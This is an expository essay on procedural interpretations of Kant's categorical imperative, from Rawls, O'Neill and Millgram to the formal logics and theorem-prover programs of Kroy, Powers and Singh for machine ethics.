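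In a later lecture, Rawls tries a shorter list of only two needs. People need security and order in society, and they need conditions in which they can develop and use their capacity to form, revise and pursue their own ends. Neither need depends on any particular idea of happiness. Rawls assumes that these two needs are enough to rule out any maxim of indifference, but he does not explain how. One possible argument is that nobody becomes a rational adult without years of care, and in the world of indifference a child receives care only while it suits somebody's interests. Most parents would no doubt still look after their children out of love, but nothing would protect a child whose parents did not.

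Kant uses the phrase only a few times and never discusses the problem that Rawls uses it to address. Rawls calls the result an amendment or addition to Kant's account, Kantian in spirit, and offers it "with some hesitation" because there may be better ways to deal with the problem.

Rawls's version also changes what counts as a contradiction in the will. The agent compares several worlds instead of looking for an inconsistency within one, and may have to estimate the rough balance of effects on true needs over time. The verdict therefore depends on forecasts, which sounds much like the reasoning from consequences that Mill thought he had found in Kant. Unlike Mill's utilitarianism, however, Rawls's version does not add up everyone's happiness, and it leaves out most of what people happen to want.

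The comparison also needs alternatives. Rawls compares indifference with a single rule of mutual aid, which is enough to show what is wrong with indifference but not how much we should help. People could follow a rule of helping whenever it takes less than an hour, or only when nobody better placed is nearby, and a list of needs does not obviously settle which of the resulting worlds to prefer.

### Two limits on what the agent may know

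Appealing to true needs does not answer every objection. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century English utilitarian, imagined a strong man who hates being indebted to anyone. In a moment of real distress, he might want help. But he may reasonably expect that, over their lives as a whole, he and others like him would do better if everybody looked after themselves. He can admit that he has the same needs as other people and still choose to take the risk of meeting them alone.

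Rawls answers by limiting the information the agent may use at step 4. The agent must ignore the particular features of individuals, including their own, and the specific content of anyone's final ends. They must also reason as if they did not know what place they would have in the universalized world. The strong man then cannot appeal to his strength or his dislike of favours. In a society of nobles and serfs, a noble cannot endorse a rule that nobles help only one another, because that rule is attractive only to someone who knows he is a noble.

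Rawls finds some support for both limits in Kant, though he says only that Kant "may have assumed" them. Kant's *Groundwork* describes an ideal community, the realm of ends, which we conceive by setting aside personal differences and the content of people's private ends. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant tells us to ask whether we would freely assent to belonging to an order of things in which everyone was indifferent to others' needs. Rawls thinks the answer must depend on what we know about our place in that order, since someone guaranteed a place at the top might well assent.

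General knowledge remains available, since without it nobody could work out the universalized world. Rawls introduces the limits on information for the decision whether to will that world, and they cannot apply to the whole procedure. At step 1, the maxim has to be rational given the agent's own desires and circumstances, and a borrower who did not know that he needed money would have no maxim to test. An agent therefore uses full information about their own life when forming the maxim, and much less when judging the world it would produce. A program would need to keep the two sets of information separate.

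### How close is this to the veil of ignorance?

Rawls sets similar limits in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagines people choosing the principles of justice for their society in a situation he calls the original position. There, nobody knows their class, social status or natural talents. This lack of knowledge, which Rawls calls the veil of ignorance, stops people from choosing principles that favour themselves.

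The two devices are similar, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* explains that they have different tasks: the categorical imperative tests individual maxims, while the original position is meant to identify principles of justice. Bird-Pollan adds that Rawls moves moral reflection from "I" to "we", and doubts that the outcome of public deliberation binds me in the same way as a conclusion I reach myself.

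| | CI-procedure | Original position |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | one agent's maxim | principles of justice for a society's main institutions |
| Who reasons | the agent who wants to act on the maxim | parties who represent the citizens and must all agree |
| When information is limited | at step 4, after the agent has formed a maxim | throughout the choice |
| Result | the agent may, or may not, act on the maxim | principles for judging institutions |

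Someone who applies the procedure to the deceitful promise starts with their own plan and checks whether they may carry it out, without designing a society or bargaining with anyone.

Scholars disagree about how deep the similarity between the CI-procedure and the original position goes. Chen (2026), in *Theoretical Sources of Rawls's Justice as Fairness*, finds three essential parallels: both devices justify principles to separate individuals, place reasonable constraints on rational self-interest, and admit general facts about human life. Chen reports that Thomas Pogge denied in 1981 that the agent in the CI-procedure and the parties in the original position could be in parallel situations. An earlier article, *Rawls's original position and Kant's categorical imperative procedure* (Chen, 2024), even called the original position a development of the CI-procedure.

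Chen also traces the veil of ignorance to the limits on information at step 4, but the dates make this doubtful. Rawls published the veil in 1971 and made Kant the main subject of his ethics course only in the mid-1970s. *A Theory of Justice* already likens the original position to Kant's view of free and equal rational beings. But since Rawls could find only hints of the limits in Kant's text, it seems at least as likely that he was reading his own idea back into Kant.

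### "There is no such algorithm"

Although the CI-procedure has numbered steps, Rawls calls it a serious misconception to treat it as an algorithm that produces correct judgments more or less mechanically. "There is no such algorithm, and Kant knows this," he writes. He also denies that it is a set of debating rules for trapping liars and cynics into giving themselves away. Someone who lies about their maxim at step 1 can get whatever result they like.

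One of his reasons is that the procedure presupposes moral sensibility and a capacity for judgment, which people develop by growing up in a society. A person must already see that wanting to make a deceitful promise raises a moral question, or they would not think to test the maxim. They must also care about the answer. Rawls sees the procedure as a way for such people to get clearer about what they should do.

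Even so, he expects people who apply it intelligently and conscientiously, with roughly the same beliefs and information, to reach roughly the same judgments. If they often could not agree, he thinks, their judgments would only express their states of mind. When they do disagree, they should be able to point to a cause, such as evidence that is hard to assess or reasons that are finely balanced.

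Rawls compares Kant's constructivism to arithmetic, where a procedure generates each natural number from the one before. In both cases, a judgment is correct if it results from correctly following the right procedure and relies only on true premises. A machine can generate the natural numbers, and it could manage steps 2 and 3, which amount to changing "I" to "everyone" and an instruction to a description. Steps 1 and 4 are harder, because somebody has to identify the maxim on which the agent sincerely acts, work out how a whole society would settle down, and decide which needs count. For step 4, Rawls offers no method beyond thinking it through "as best we can".

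Rawls also did not regard the procedure as finished. He says that he "laid out" the conditions Kant seems to rely on in his examples rather than constructing the procedure himself, and that critical reflection may always show the need for changes. According to Herman's foreword, Rawls came to think that the procedure's details mattered much less than its purpose, which was to show how a formal procedure could model a kind of rationality that goes beyond finding means to ends.

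## Where do O'Neill and Rawls disagree, and what objection do they share?

Rawls said that he followed O'Neill apart from minor variations, and their tests work in almost the same way on false promises. The tests differ much more on refusing to help. Millgram (2003), in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, sets out the procedure they share and gives a simple version of the maxim: when someone needs a hand, I will not help, because I have other things to do with my time. O'Neill and Rawls both forbid acting on this maxim, though both accept that a world where everyone acted on it is conceivable.

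They may concede too much. Millgram mentions Candace Vogler's objection to Hobbes's state of nature, that human beings are too vulnerable to grow up in such a world. If they also could not grow up in a world without help, the maxim of not helping others leads to a contradiction in conception, and on the usual classification the duty to help would then leave no room for choice.

O'Neill would ask whether the maxim is the person's underlying principle, since "I have other things to do" may hide something else, such as contempt for people who can't cope. Rawls would ask whether the maxim is sincere and makes sense in the person's situation. His form for maxims allows exceptions, such as helping when that benefits the helper. Unlike Rawls, O'Neill also tests the contrary maxim.

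O'Neill assumes only that agents intend the means to their ends and keep their intentions consistent. Rawls also assumes that they have true human needs and put these before their other wants. Neither's argument for helping others holds for every possible rational being. Millgram points out that there could be creatures able to do alone whatever they set out to do, who would have no reason to will that help be available. Glasgow (2008), in *Is Kantian Ethics Self-Refuting?*, adds that the usual argument for helping arguably fails even for a human alone on a desert island.

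O'Neill lets agents use everything they know about themselves, including how rich or strong they are, while Rawls requires them to set this knowledge aside when they decide whether they could will the universalized world. They also disagree about why a maxim of refusing to help others fails. O'Neill points to a conflict among the agent's own intentions, while Rawls argues that agents would prefer a world with a rule of mutual aid.

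| Premise used to reject the refusal to help | O'Neill | Rawls |
|---|---|---|
| If everyone acted on the maxim, nobody could count on help | needed | needed |
| Whoever intends an end must intend the indispensable means | needed | not needed |
| The agent will have some ends that require help | needed | not needed |
| Everyone has true human needs, which come before other wants | not needed | needed |
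| A rule of mutual aid would meet those needs more reliably | not needed | needed |
| The agent judges the world without knowing their own place in it | not needed | needed |

O'Neill's list is shorter and easier to accept than Rawls's, but the premise about the agent's ends is weak. Sidgwick's strong man might resolve to take up only projects he can finish alone. O'Neill's principles alone do not block this escape, though Barbara Herman has an argument meant to do so. Rawls's version blocks it because the man may not take his own strength into account.

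Rawls's objection about the woman driving to her sister's wedding seems weaker against O'Neill than he supposed. A law that people help each other sometimes might take up the woman's afternoon, but it does not remove any of the means on which her projects in general depend, whereas universal refusal to help removes one of the most important. But this reply depends on comparing how badly the two laws interfere with people's lives, so O'Neill needs some of the weighing that Rawls does openly.

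### Does Rawls describe people who do not exist?

O'Neill's best-known criticism of Rawls concerns his constructivism as a whole. Constructivists look for a position between realism, the view that moral truths exist independently of us, and relativism, the view that they depend on a culture or tradition. In *Constructivisms in ethics*, an essay from the late 1980s, O'Neill (2012) reports that Rawls's critics doubt that he found a stable position of this kind. Marey (2021), in *On Onora O’Neill’s Critique of Rawls, and on Rawls’ non-Kantianism*, reconstructs O'Neill's own objections. The most important here is her claim that Rawls idealizes people when he should only abstract from their differences.

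To abstract is to leave out things that are true of people, while to idealize is to rely on "predicates that are false of them", a phrase Marey quotes from O'Neill. A swimming pool's safety rules abstract if they ignore the swimmers' names and jobs, and idealize if they assume that everyone in the water can swim. Abstraction is unavoidable because no principle can mention everything about everyone. An abstract principle still applies to everyone it covers, but an idealized one may fail people who do not fit its description. The philosopher Charles Mills later developed this point into a criticism of theories of justice that leave out oppression and assume that everyone obeys the rules.

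O'Neill directed her criticism at the original position, and it may apply only in part to the CI-procedure. The limits on information at step 4 look like plain abstraction, because the agent ignores facts and adds none. Rawls's appeal to true human needs is harder to defend. Millgram regards these needs as an adaptation of "primary goods", the things that Rawls assumes everyone in the original position wants. Ranking these needs above all other wants does not fit a hunger striker, who puts a political cause before food and need not be irrational.

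Marey also explains O'Neill's charge that Rawls's theory is heteronomous, meaning that its principles depend on ends that people happen to have. On this view, Rawls relies on instrumental reasoning, which can identify means to ends but cannot determine which ends to pursue. A fixed list of goods then favours people whose ends those goods serve.

In *Rawls and Kantian Constructivism* (2012), Kaufman defends Rawls against O'Neill and other critics, arguing that they exaggerate the difference between Kant's decision procedure and Rawls's and take too narrow a view of Kant's moral thought. Bird-Pollan argues that rationality in Rawls's theory requires reciprocity and is moral, not merely instrumental, which would answer the charge that the theory is heteronomous.

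The best defense of Rawls against the charge of idealization is probably that real people adopt the ideal agent's viewpoint only to judge their actual maxims, much as a juror sets aside inadmissible evidence they have heard. This is convincing for the limits on information. It is less convincing for the ranking of needs, because the juror only has to disregard something, while the hunger striker has to accept priorities they don't hold. O'Neill's agents are also idealized, in a milder way, since real people often neglect the means to their ends. Unlike the hunger striker, though, those people fail by their own standards.

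### Silber's procedural formalism

The philosopher John Silber offered another procedural reading in his 1974 essay "Procedural Formalism in Kant's Ethics". For Silber, Kant's principle is formal because it prescribes a way of judging rather than a list of duties. Agents have to think from other people's standpoints as well as their own. The prosperous man would therefore consider how his refusal looks to the person who needs his help.

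Silber's reading requires neither a list of needs nor ignorance of one's own position, but it is less definite. A proud man who imagines himself poor may imagine that he is still proud and conclude that he would want no help. *Is the Kantian Universalization Demand a Sufficient Procedure* criticizes this reading and a related one by Henry Allison, arguing that universalization cannot supply moral content by itself and that people must first adopt humanity as an end. A program built on Silber's reading would need that end as an additional premise, and it would also need a way to represent how each person in a situation sees it.

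### Does the test pass its own test?

Millgram's objection applies to both O'Neill and Rawls, as well as to Korsgaard and Herman. Millgram calls all four "New Kantians" and takes no position on whether they interpret Kant correctly. Millgram starts by applying their test to itself, asking what would happen if everybody followed it.

1. Someone who follows the CI-procedure acts on a maxim of their own: when I am making up my mind, I will act only on maxims that pass the procedure, in order to make permissible decisions. Millgram calls this the CI-maxim.
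2. All maxims have to pass the procedure, so the CI-maxim does too.
3. In the universalized world of the CI-maxim, everyone treats their policies as laws. Laws have no exceptions, so nobody ever makes an exception for anyone.
4. People need exceptions from other people's policies about as much as they need help.
5. A world without help produces a contradiction in the will, so a world without exceptions does as well. The CI-maxim fails, and nobody may act on it.

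Since contradictions in the will yield imperfect duties, Millgram concludes that New Kantians seem to have an imperfect duty to violate the categorical imperative.

A defender could argue that the CI-maxim is exempt because it is too general or too basic to count as a maxim. Millgram replies that Kant himself describes the policy of obeying the moral law, even when it thwarts all one's inclinations, as a maxim. A basic principle may not need a justification, but we would still complain if it contradicted itself. This seems right, and Korsgaard in particular could hardly object, since she has argued that reason has authority only if it can endorse itself.

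Another defender might exempt very specific intentions, such as a parking attendant's rule about permits, from testing, so that they could have exceptions. O'Neill's distinction between underlying principles and surface intentions could support this exemption. Millgram objects that nobody has drawn a clear line between maxims and other intentions. If agents draw it for themselves, a liar can say that the intention to lie was too specific to need testing, and every duty becomes a matter of discretion. O'Neill could answer that a person's underlying principle is a fact about them, even if it can be hard to discover, so they may not choose it to suit themselves.

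Millgram would rather test everything and accept the odd results. On this view, the maxim of buying clockwork trains but never selling them is impermissible, though O'Neill tried to permit it. Collectors need a more careful maxim, perhaps one that treats collecting as only one of many roles a person might have. Millgram also thinks the failure of "always be first through the door" may help explain why pushing ahead is rude.

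### How much do people need exceptions?

Millgram supports the claim about exceptions with stories from ordinary life. In Milan, Millgram needed to carry luggage up to a friend's flat before returning a rental car, but the street had no parking and the building's car park admitted only cars with permits. The guard refused to make an exception, which upset the day's plans. A former colleague of Millgram's had skipped so many high school classes that the rules called for expulsion. The school made an exception, and she owes her college education and career to it. An editor gave an author extra time after the author found a serious problem in a paper just before the deadline for a collection.

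Such cases should be common. People choose their projects without knowing most of the rules they will run into, and rule-makers cannot know everybody's projects, so it would be surprising if projects and rules never conflicted. Millgram adds that unions can threaten employers simply by promising to follow every rule.

According to Millgram, a person can go for days or weeks without asking for help. If that much dependence supports a duty to help, a similar dependence on exceptions should count equally, rather than as a minor convenience. But the severity of the need also matters, since a baby dies without care, while a traveller without a parking space is only inconvenienced.

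Rawls's version is less vulnerable to this objection than O'Neill's, because it counts only true human needs and not every end an agent may have. Millgram claims to have designed the argument to work despite this difference. The student's case gives the claim some support, since education is on Rawls's longer list of needs, but the parking space and the late paper do not obviously involve any need on that list.

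Perhaps people would need fewer exceptions in a world where everybody followed the categorical imperative, since they would lie less and help more. Millgram answers that such a world is too remote to guide us. Cars predictably kill people, so Kantians choosing a transport system might have no cars, and we could not use their world to decide when to fill up with petrol. This answer seems to miss the point, because we test a maxim about petrol by imagining everyone filling up on that maxim. We need to imagine a world of perfect Kantians only when we test the CI-maxim, and for that test it is the right world. Still, even very kind people could not foresee everyone's projects, so the argument from ignorance still holds.

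### Putting the exception into the maxim

Kantians usually reply that apparent exceptions are improvements to the rule. Korsgaard, in a 1999 essay that Millgram quotes, says we can treat a principle as "provisionally universal". We apply it to every case of a certain sort unless there is a good reason not to. When we find such a reason, we revise the principle to cover similar cases too. The guard in Milan could replace "permit holders only" with "permit holders, and travellers unloading luggage".

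Millgram gives two answers. The first is that a revised rule has different effects from an exception, because people make plans around rules. If the guard's new rule were common knowledge, drivers would count on stopping to deliver flowers or make a phone call, the car park would fill up, and the next traveller would find no space. If promising students could skip classes without penalty, many of them would, and their work would suffer. If editors always extended deadlines, authors would take on too much and deliver late. In each case, universalizing the exception defeats its purpose.

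A more careful revision avoids some of these results. The guard could admit a traveller for ten minutes when at least five spaces are free. This rule could not fill the car park, however many drivers knew about it. The school would find such a rule harder to write, because any reliable protection from expulsion gives bright students a reason to stay away.

Millgram's second answer applies to careful rules. The policy of revising one's maxims whenever they give a bad result is itself a maxim, the Revision Maxim, so it also has to pass the test. Rawls requires the agent to imagine a world that has already settled down, and by then everybody would have revised their maxims many times. The maxims would resemble a tax code, with each patch creating new loopholes that require further patches. People could no longer tell whether their maxims were universalizable, or even what those maxims required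 of them. People revise their maxims in order to act on universalizable rules, so the Revision Maxim defeats its own purpose and fails as a contradiction in conception.

People follow complicated rules whenever they speak grammatically, but Millgram points out that speakers produce new sentences without effort, whereas Kantians have produced very few new applications of the procedure and took about two hundred years to find their argument against violence. Adding a general clause such as "unless an exception is needed" does not help, because nobody can say how often it would apply, so nobody can work out the universalized world. Rawls's "unless Z" therefore needs definite contents.

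The comparison with a tax code shows only that revision could go badly wrong. The guard needs to know only the rules of one car park, and can stop revising when a further detail is not worth adding. Millgram's argument also depends on how much complexity people can handle. A program could store and apply much longer maxims than a person, though it would still have to predict how people would plan around them.

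### Could be a law, or is a law?

Glasgow disputes the claim that people who follow the procedure must treat their own maxims as laws. Kant tells us to act *as if* our maxim were to become a law of nature. The agent has to ask whether the maxim could be a law, but doesn't have to adopt it as one. Someone who jogs every Saturday may decide to hike instead. If both maxims could be universal laws, this person has followed Kant's test throughout without ever treating jogging as a law.

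The guard in Milan can likewise switch from "permit holders only" to "permit holders plus the occasional road-weary traveler", provided that the second maxim could also be a universal law. If it could, everyone can follow the test even though exceptions are needed. Glasgow argues that Millgram can avoid this conclusion only by holding that no maxim containing an exception could be a universal law. That would revive the old charge that Kant's test produces only absolute rules, a charge Millgram explicitly rejects.

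Glasgow's distinction is convincing, and it refutes the claim that a world of Kantians must be a world without exceptions. The dilemma is less convincing, because it leaves out the possibility that some maxims with exceptions pass the test, but too few to give people the flexibility they need. Millgram says something close to this, conceding that some exceptions survive universalization but judging that people could not manage with those alone. Glasgow does not discuss the overcrowded car park or the students who stop attending. Neither side has tried to count how many useful exceptions people could turn into rules without making them useless, so that question remains open.

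Piper (2012), in *Kant's Self-Legislation Procedure Reconsidered*, draws a similar distinction from Kant's text. Piper finds thirty-eight "universal law" formulations in the *Groundwork* and notes that under the best-known one, the agent must be able to will the maxim's universalization but need not actually will it. Piper considers Millgram's attack ultimately self-defeating, but retains the two contradiction tests only in a weaker role. Piper also holds that Kant's account of reason undermines his hope of deriving particular duties from universal law, and with it the New Kantian plan for a workable decision procedure.

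## What did Kroy and Powers propose before any program was written?

In 1976, a year after O'Neill's *Acting on Principle*, the philosopher Moshe Kroy published *A Partial Formalization of Kant's Categorical Imperative* in the journal *Kant-Studien*. Kroy formalized parts of both the Formula of Universal Law and the Formula of Humanity. According to Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), he used the possible-world semantics of the logician Jaakko Hintikka. In such semantics, an act is permissible for someone if they do it in at least one ideal world.

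According to Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), Kroy's central idea is that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. If Ax means "x does A", we can write this as ∃xP(Ax) → ∀xP(Ax). It follows that an act forbidden to one person is forbidden to all, since if anyone were permitted to do it, everyone would be. The same holds for duties, because a duty to do A is a prohibition on omitting it. A borrower who permits himself to make a false promise must therefore permit everyone else to make one, which fits Kant's aim of catching people who make exceptions for themselves.

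The formula works only if the description of the act contains no names. Anna may spend Anna's savings, but it doesn't follow that everyone may spend Anna's savings. Before applying the formula, somebody has to redescribe the act as spending one's own savings. Olson considers Kroy's way of universalizing similar to the one in Olson's own logic, which replaces names with variables.

### What equal permission leaves open

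Suppose Anna and Ben both wonder whether they may make false promises. Kroy's principle implies that either both may or neither may. We can therefore use it to extend a verdict from one person to another, but not to reach the first verdict. This explains why Singh, who later ran Kroy's formula in a theorem prover, could not use it to derive a prohibition on either false promises or murder.

The principle also doesn't require anyone to imagine a universalized world. "Each person may do A", or ∀xP(Ax), is weaker than "it is permissible that everyone does A", or P(∀xAx). For example, if Anna and Ben run a shop, there might be just two ideal worlds, one where Anna takes Friday off while Ben works and one where they swap. Each of them may take Friday off, so Kroy's condition holds, but it is not permissible for both to take it off. Kant's test begins with the world where everyone acts on the maxim,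 and the borrower's plan fails in that world.

Singh adds that Kroy's formula evaluates acts, while Kant evaluates maxims. An actor on stage and a dishonest borrower can both say "I'll pay you back on Friday." A formula that evaluates acts cannot distinguish the two unless the description of each act includes the speaker's purpose.

Olson objects that Kroy formalized only a more trivial principle, the negative form of the Golden Rule, which tells us not to do to others what we do not want done to ourselves. The principle that Singh reports is close to this rule but doesn't mention what anyone wants. It implies that if I may read your letters, then you may read mine. If I dislike that prospect, I have a reason not to claim the permission, but that reason depends on what I want. In that respect the principle is even weaker than the Golden Rule, which prohibits something once we know what people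 dislike. Kant called the Golden Rule trivial in a footnote to the *Groundwork*, partly because a criminal could use it to argue against the judge.

### Powers's Kantian machine

Almost thirty years later, the philosopher Thomas Powers asked what a machine would need to reason as Kant recommends. By then, researchers had begun to work on machine ethics, which aims to build machines that can work out the right thing to do. Powers raised the question at an artificial intelligence symposium in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005). He discussed it at greater length in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), which first appeared as a journal article in 2006.

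In the longer work, Powers begins with the point that tools are neither ethical nor unethical in themselves, even though a person can calm a riot by speaking on television or kill someone with a hammer. To be ethical in itself, a machine would need something like practical reasoning. Powers would be content with an imitation of ethical deliberation, and remarks that many humans may do no better. Utilitarians already offer a method that suits computers: add up the expected benefits of each option and choose the one with the largest total. Kant's theory is also promising because it produces rules for action, and computers handle rules well.

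Powers distinguishes three views of the categorical imperative: as a test of mere consistency, as commonsense reasoning about what to do, or as a demand that an agent's maxims cohere with one another. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, match these with deontic logic, nonmonotonic logic and belief revision, respectively. They also point out that Powers gives no detailed formalization and no program.

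### Checking a maxim for consistency

On the mere consistency view, a machine deduces actions directly from facts. It checks whether a maxim is consistent and then classifies the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Suppose the machine has to assess Anna's plan to get a loan by making a false promise, and it receives three statements.

1. Everyone who needs money makes a false promise of repayment.
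2. Anna needs money.
3. Anna gets a loan by means of her promise.

The first statement is the universalized maxim, the second gives the circumstances, and the third is that Anna achieves her purpose. The machine finds no contradiction, because it has no information about how making false promises affects getting loans. A programmer then adds two more statements.

4. If everyone who needs money makes a false promise of repayment, nobody believes such a promise from anyone who needs money.
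5. Nobody gets a loan by means of a promise that no one believes.

The machine deduces from statements 1, 2 and 4 that nobody believes Anna, and then from statement 5 that she gets no loan. This contradicts statement 3, so the machine can classify the maxim as forbidden. Powers suggests strengthening the consistency test in a similar way, with subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules.

Powers worries that, without such additions, the test may be vacuous, because it would forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. In the example, a machine that has only the first three statements cannot rule out a world in which Anna is the only person who ever needs money. In that world, "everyone who needs money makes a false promise" describes a single successful lie, so universalizing the maxim makes no difference. The machine would reject only a plan that nobody could carry out even once, such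 as making a promise without promising anything.

A maxim that applies to everybody at all times cannot pass in this way. O'Neill's example of buying clockwork trains but never selling them fails if everyone adopts it, but the machine can detect this only if someone has specified, in a rule or in the wording of the maxim, that every purchase has a seller.

The programmer must also be careful about which rules to add. The rule "Never deceive a lender" would condemn Anna's plan immediately, but only because the programmer had already decided that deceiving lenders is wrong. Statement 4 is more acceptable because it concerns what people would believe and leaves open what they ought to do. Subsidiary maxims seem riskier than factual rules because a maxim already prescribes an action.

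### Purposes and circumstances

The contradiction depends on Anna's purpose. If the programmer deletes statement 3, the remaining statements are consistent, because a world in which Anna makes a false promise and gets no money is not contradictory.

The circumstances in a maxim can also change the result. Suppose the maxim is about people who need money *and were born on a Tuesday*. The machine can no longer infer from the universal version that everyone who needs money lies, so statement 4 does not apply and the maxim passes. According to Singh, Powers recognized that deciding which circumstances are morally relevant is a challenge for automating Kant's ethics, and briefly sketched solutions from O'Neill, Silber and Rawls.

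The works that Powers cites suggest different answers. O'Neill's *Constructions of Reason* reprints the essay that distinguishes underlying principles from surface intentions, and by that distinction the Tuesday is probably a surface detail. Silber's "Procedural Formalism in Kant's Ethics" would have Anna consider the lender's standpoint, from which her day of birth makes no difference to the deception. For Rawls, Powers cites the 1980 lectures on constructivism in general, not the 1989 essay on the CI-procedure. All three help a person think about a maxim, but a programmer would still have to turn them into a rule for accepting or rejecting details.

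### Conclusions that a machine can withdraw

Statement 4 describes a world in which all needy borrowers lie. In the actual world only some do, and lenders keep lending. Olson credits Powers with observing that a practice like promising survives occasional defeats, which the standard symbols ∀ ("every") and ∃ ("at least one") cannot express. Trust presumably collapses somewhere between one borrower lying and all of them lying, but neither symbol means "most".

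The commonsense view addresses this with nonmonotonic logic, in which new premises can remove a conclusion, as they never can in ordinary logic. This is closer to how people reason when they assume that a shop is open until they see a closed sign on the door. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, identify the computer scientist Ray Reiter's default logic as a suitable choice for this view. Reiter's was one of several nonmonotonic logics that artificial intelligence researchers proposed in the early 1980s (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Defeasible Reasoning*).

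Reiter's defaults have the form α : β / γ. If the machine accepts α, and β is consistent with everything else it accepts, then it may conclude γ. A default about trust could be

promises(x) : believed(x) / believed(x).

In words, if x promises repayment and nothing indicates that the lender disbelieves x, the machine concludes that the lender believes x. Suppose the machine also has a firm rule that lenders never believe a promise they know to be false. It then receives the following facts one after another.

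| New fact | Conclusion about Anna |
|---|---|
| Anna promises repayment | the lender believes her |
| Ben broke his promise last year | the lender still believes her |
| Anna needs money, everyone who needs money promises falsely, and lenders know both these facts | the lender does not believe her |

Ben's broken promise does not damage Anna's credit. The third row adds the universalized maxim, and the machine withdraws its earlier conclusion. It can now find the contradiction in Anna's plan using a general fact about lenders, without a special premise about what happens when everybody lies.

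Dyoub and colleagues say that nonmonotonic logic can also represent the conditions that defeat a maxim. If I have promised to meet a friend at noon, the machine concludes that I ought to go. If it is then told that a stranger has collapsed beside me and nobody else can help, it withdraws that conclusion. Rawls's "unless Z" also allows exceptions, but a default lets the programmer keep them outside the maxim and add more as they come up. This is convenient, but it is open to Millgram's objection that nobody can work out a maxim's universalized world if its exceptions are open-ended.

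Singh lists automating a nonmonotonic logic among the technical challenges Powers raised. This is difficult partly because the machine must confirm that β is consistent with everything else it accepts before using a default. No algorithm can always determine whether statements in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", are consistent.

Defaults can also conflict. If I have promised to be at a wedding and at the airport at the same time, Reiter's logic produces two consistent sets of conclusions, one in which I ought to go to the wedding and one in which I ought to go to the airport, and does not choose between them. Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, argues from Kant's philosophy of law that a logic for legal duties should expose such conflicts instead of working around them, so that people can explicitly qualify the rights and duties that cause them.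 Wright's argument concerns enforceable law, but someone with two conflicting maxims might also do better to revise one.

### Keeping a system of maxims coherent

Powers's third view is that ethical deliberation follows a logic similar to that of belief revision. Powers cites *Knowledge in Flux* (1988) by the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who studied how a rational person should change their beliefs when a new one conflicts with the old. The person first gives up just enough old beliefs to remove the conflict, then adds the new one. Dyoub and colleagues explain that a machine would build up its system of maxims in a similar way, one maxim at a time.

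Suppose a receptionist acts on the maxim "I answer every question truthfully". A caller asks for a client's address, which a truthful answer would reveal. The receptionist wants to adopt the maxim "I never reveal a client's address". To avoid a conflict, the receptionist could give up the old maxim completely or keep a weaker version, such as answering truthfully except when asked about an address.

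Consistency alone does not determine which change to make. The receptionist could even restore it by keeping both maxims and giving up the belief that anybody called. To make such choices, Gärdenfors ranks beliefs by how reluctant a person is to abandon them. For a system of maxims, somebody would have to supply a moral ranking and also protect the facts from revision.

The order in which the maxims arrive also matters. In Gärdenfors's theory of revision, an agent always accepts the new belief and gives up old ones that conflict with it. If the receptionist had started with the maxim about addresses and later adopted the one about truthful answers, truthfulness would have overridden secrecy. Two machines that learned the same maxims in a different order could therefore end up with opposite duties, which is hard to accept in a theory meant to bind every rational agent equally. Dyoub and colleagues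 say it is unclear how a machine could carry out the update that Powers envisages.

Coherence is also much easier to achieve than universalizability. A swindler who resolves to cheat strangers, be honest with friends and never lend money has a coherent set of maxims. To find anything wrong with them, the machine would still have to work out what would happen if everyone acted as the swindler does, which requires the same facts about trust that it needed to judge Anna's promise.

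## How does Singh's theorem-prover program reach a verdict?

Singh built a program to test maxims in 2022, for a bachelor's thesis at Harvard. Kroy had written a formula and Powers had described what a Kantian machine would need, but neither had built one. A user of Singh's program writes a maxim and some background facts in logical notation, and the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL searches for a proof that acting on the maxim is obligatory, permissible or forbidden.

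Singh wanted people to be able to check the program's reasoning. An earlier program, Delphi, learned from a large collection of human moral judgements, and early versions gave the verdict that one should commit genocide if it makes everyone happy. Delphi follows no explicit theory, so nobody could trace that verdict to a mistaken premise. Singh's program uses the theorem prover Isabelle, which lists the facts used in each proof.

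### The logic underneath

The program uses a dyadic deontic logic, built on the two-place operator O(q | p). The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed this logic to handle duties that arise when somebody has broken another duty.

Such duties can produce contradictions in standard deontic logic, as Benzmüller and Parent (2018) showed in *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* with an example from European data protection law. They gave Isabelle four premises: a company must process personal data lawfully, it must keep data that it has processed lawfully, it must erase data that it has processed unlawfully, and it has processed some data unlawfully. In standard deontic logic these premises contradict one another, and a contradiction entails everything, so Isabelle proved that the company must erase the data, that it must not erase them, and that there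 is a duty to kill the boss. With the same premises in Carmo and Jones's logic, the contradiction disappeared, and of the three duties Isabelle could prove only the duty to erase the data.

In Carmo and Jones's logic, a context is a set of possible worlds. A function called *ob* maps each context to the propositions that are obligatory in it. O(q | p) is true if q is obligatory in the set of worlds where p is true. The function must satisfy five conditions.

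| Condition on duties | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing impossible is obligatory | Nobody has a duty to be in two cities at once |
| Only what happens within the context matters | Given that it is raining, a duty to carry an umbrella is the same as a duty to carry one in the rain |
| Duties that can be met together combine into one | If Anna ought to feed the cat and ought to phone her mother, and can do both, she ought to do both |
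| A duty in a narrow context implies an either-or duty in a wider one | If Anna ought to pay for a vase given that she broke it, then in general she ought either not to break it or to pay |
| A duty carries over to a narrower context if it can still be met there | Anna's duty to feed the cat still holds given that it is Sunday |

Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent translated this logic into the language of Isabelle/HOL in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018). They proved that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation follows from the translated conditions. Each formula becomes a function that returns true or false for each world, and connectives such as "not" and "if" are evaluated one world at a time. For example, ¬(p → q) is true at a world if p is true and q is false there. Singh reused this code and added about 100 lines.

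### Five definitions and an axiom

The new lines define having a maxim, willing it, and being able to universalize it. In the table, s is the person whose maxim the program is testing, and ↔ means "if and only if".

| Term | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Maxim | (C, A, G) | In circumstances C, do act A for goal G |
| s wills the maxim | C → A(s), in every world | Whenever C holds, s does A |
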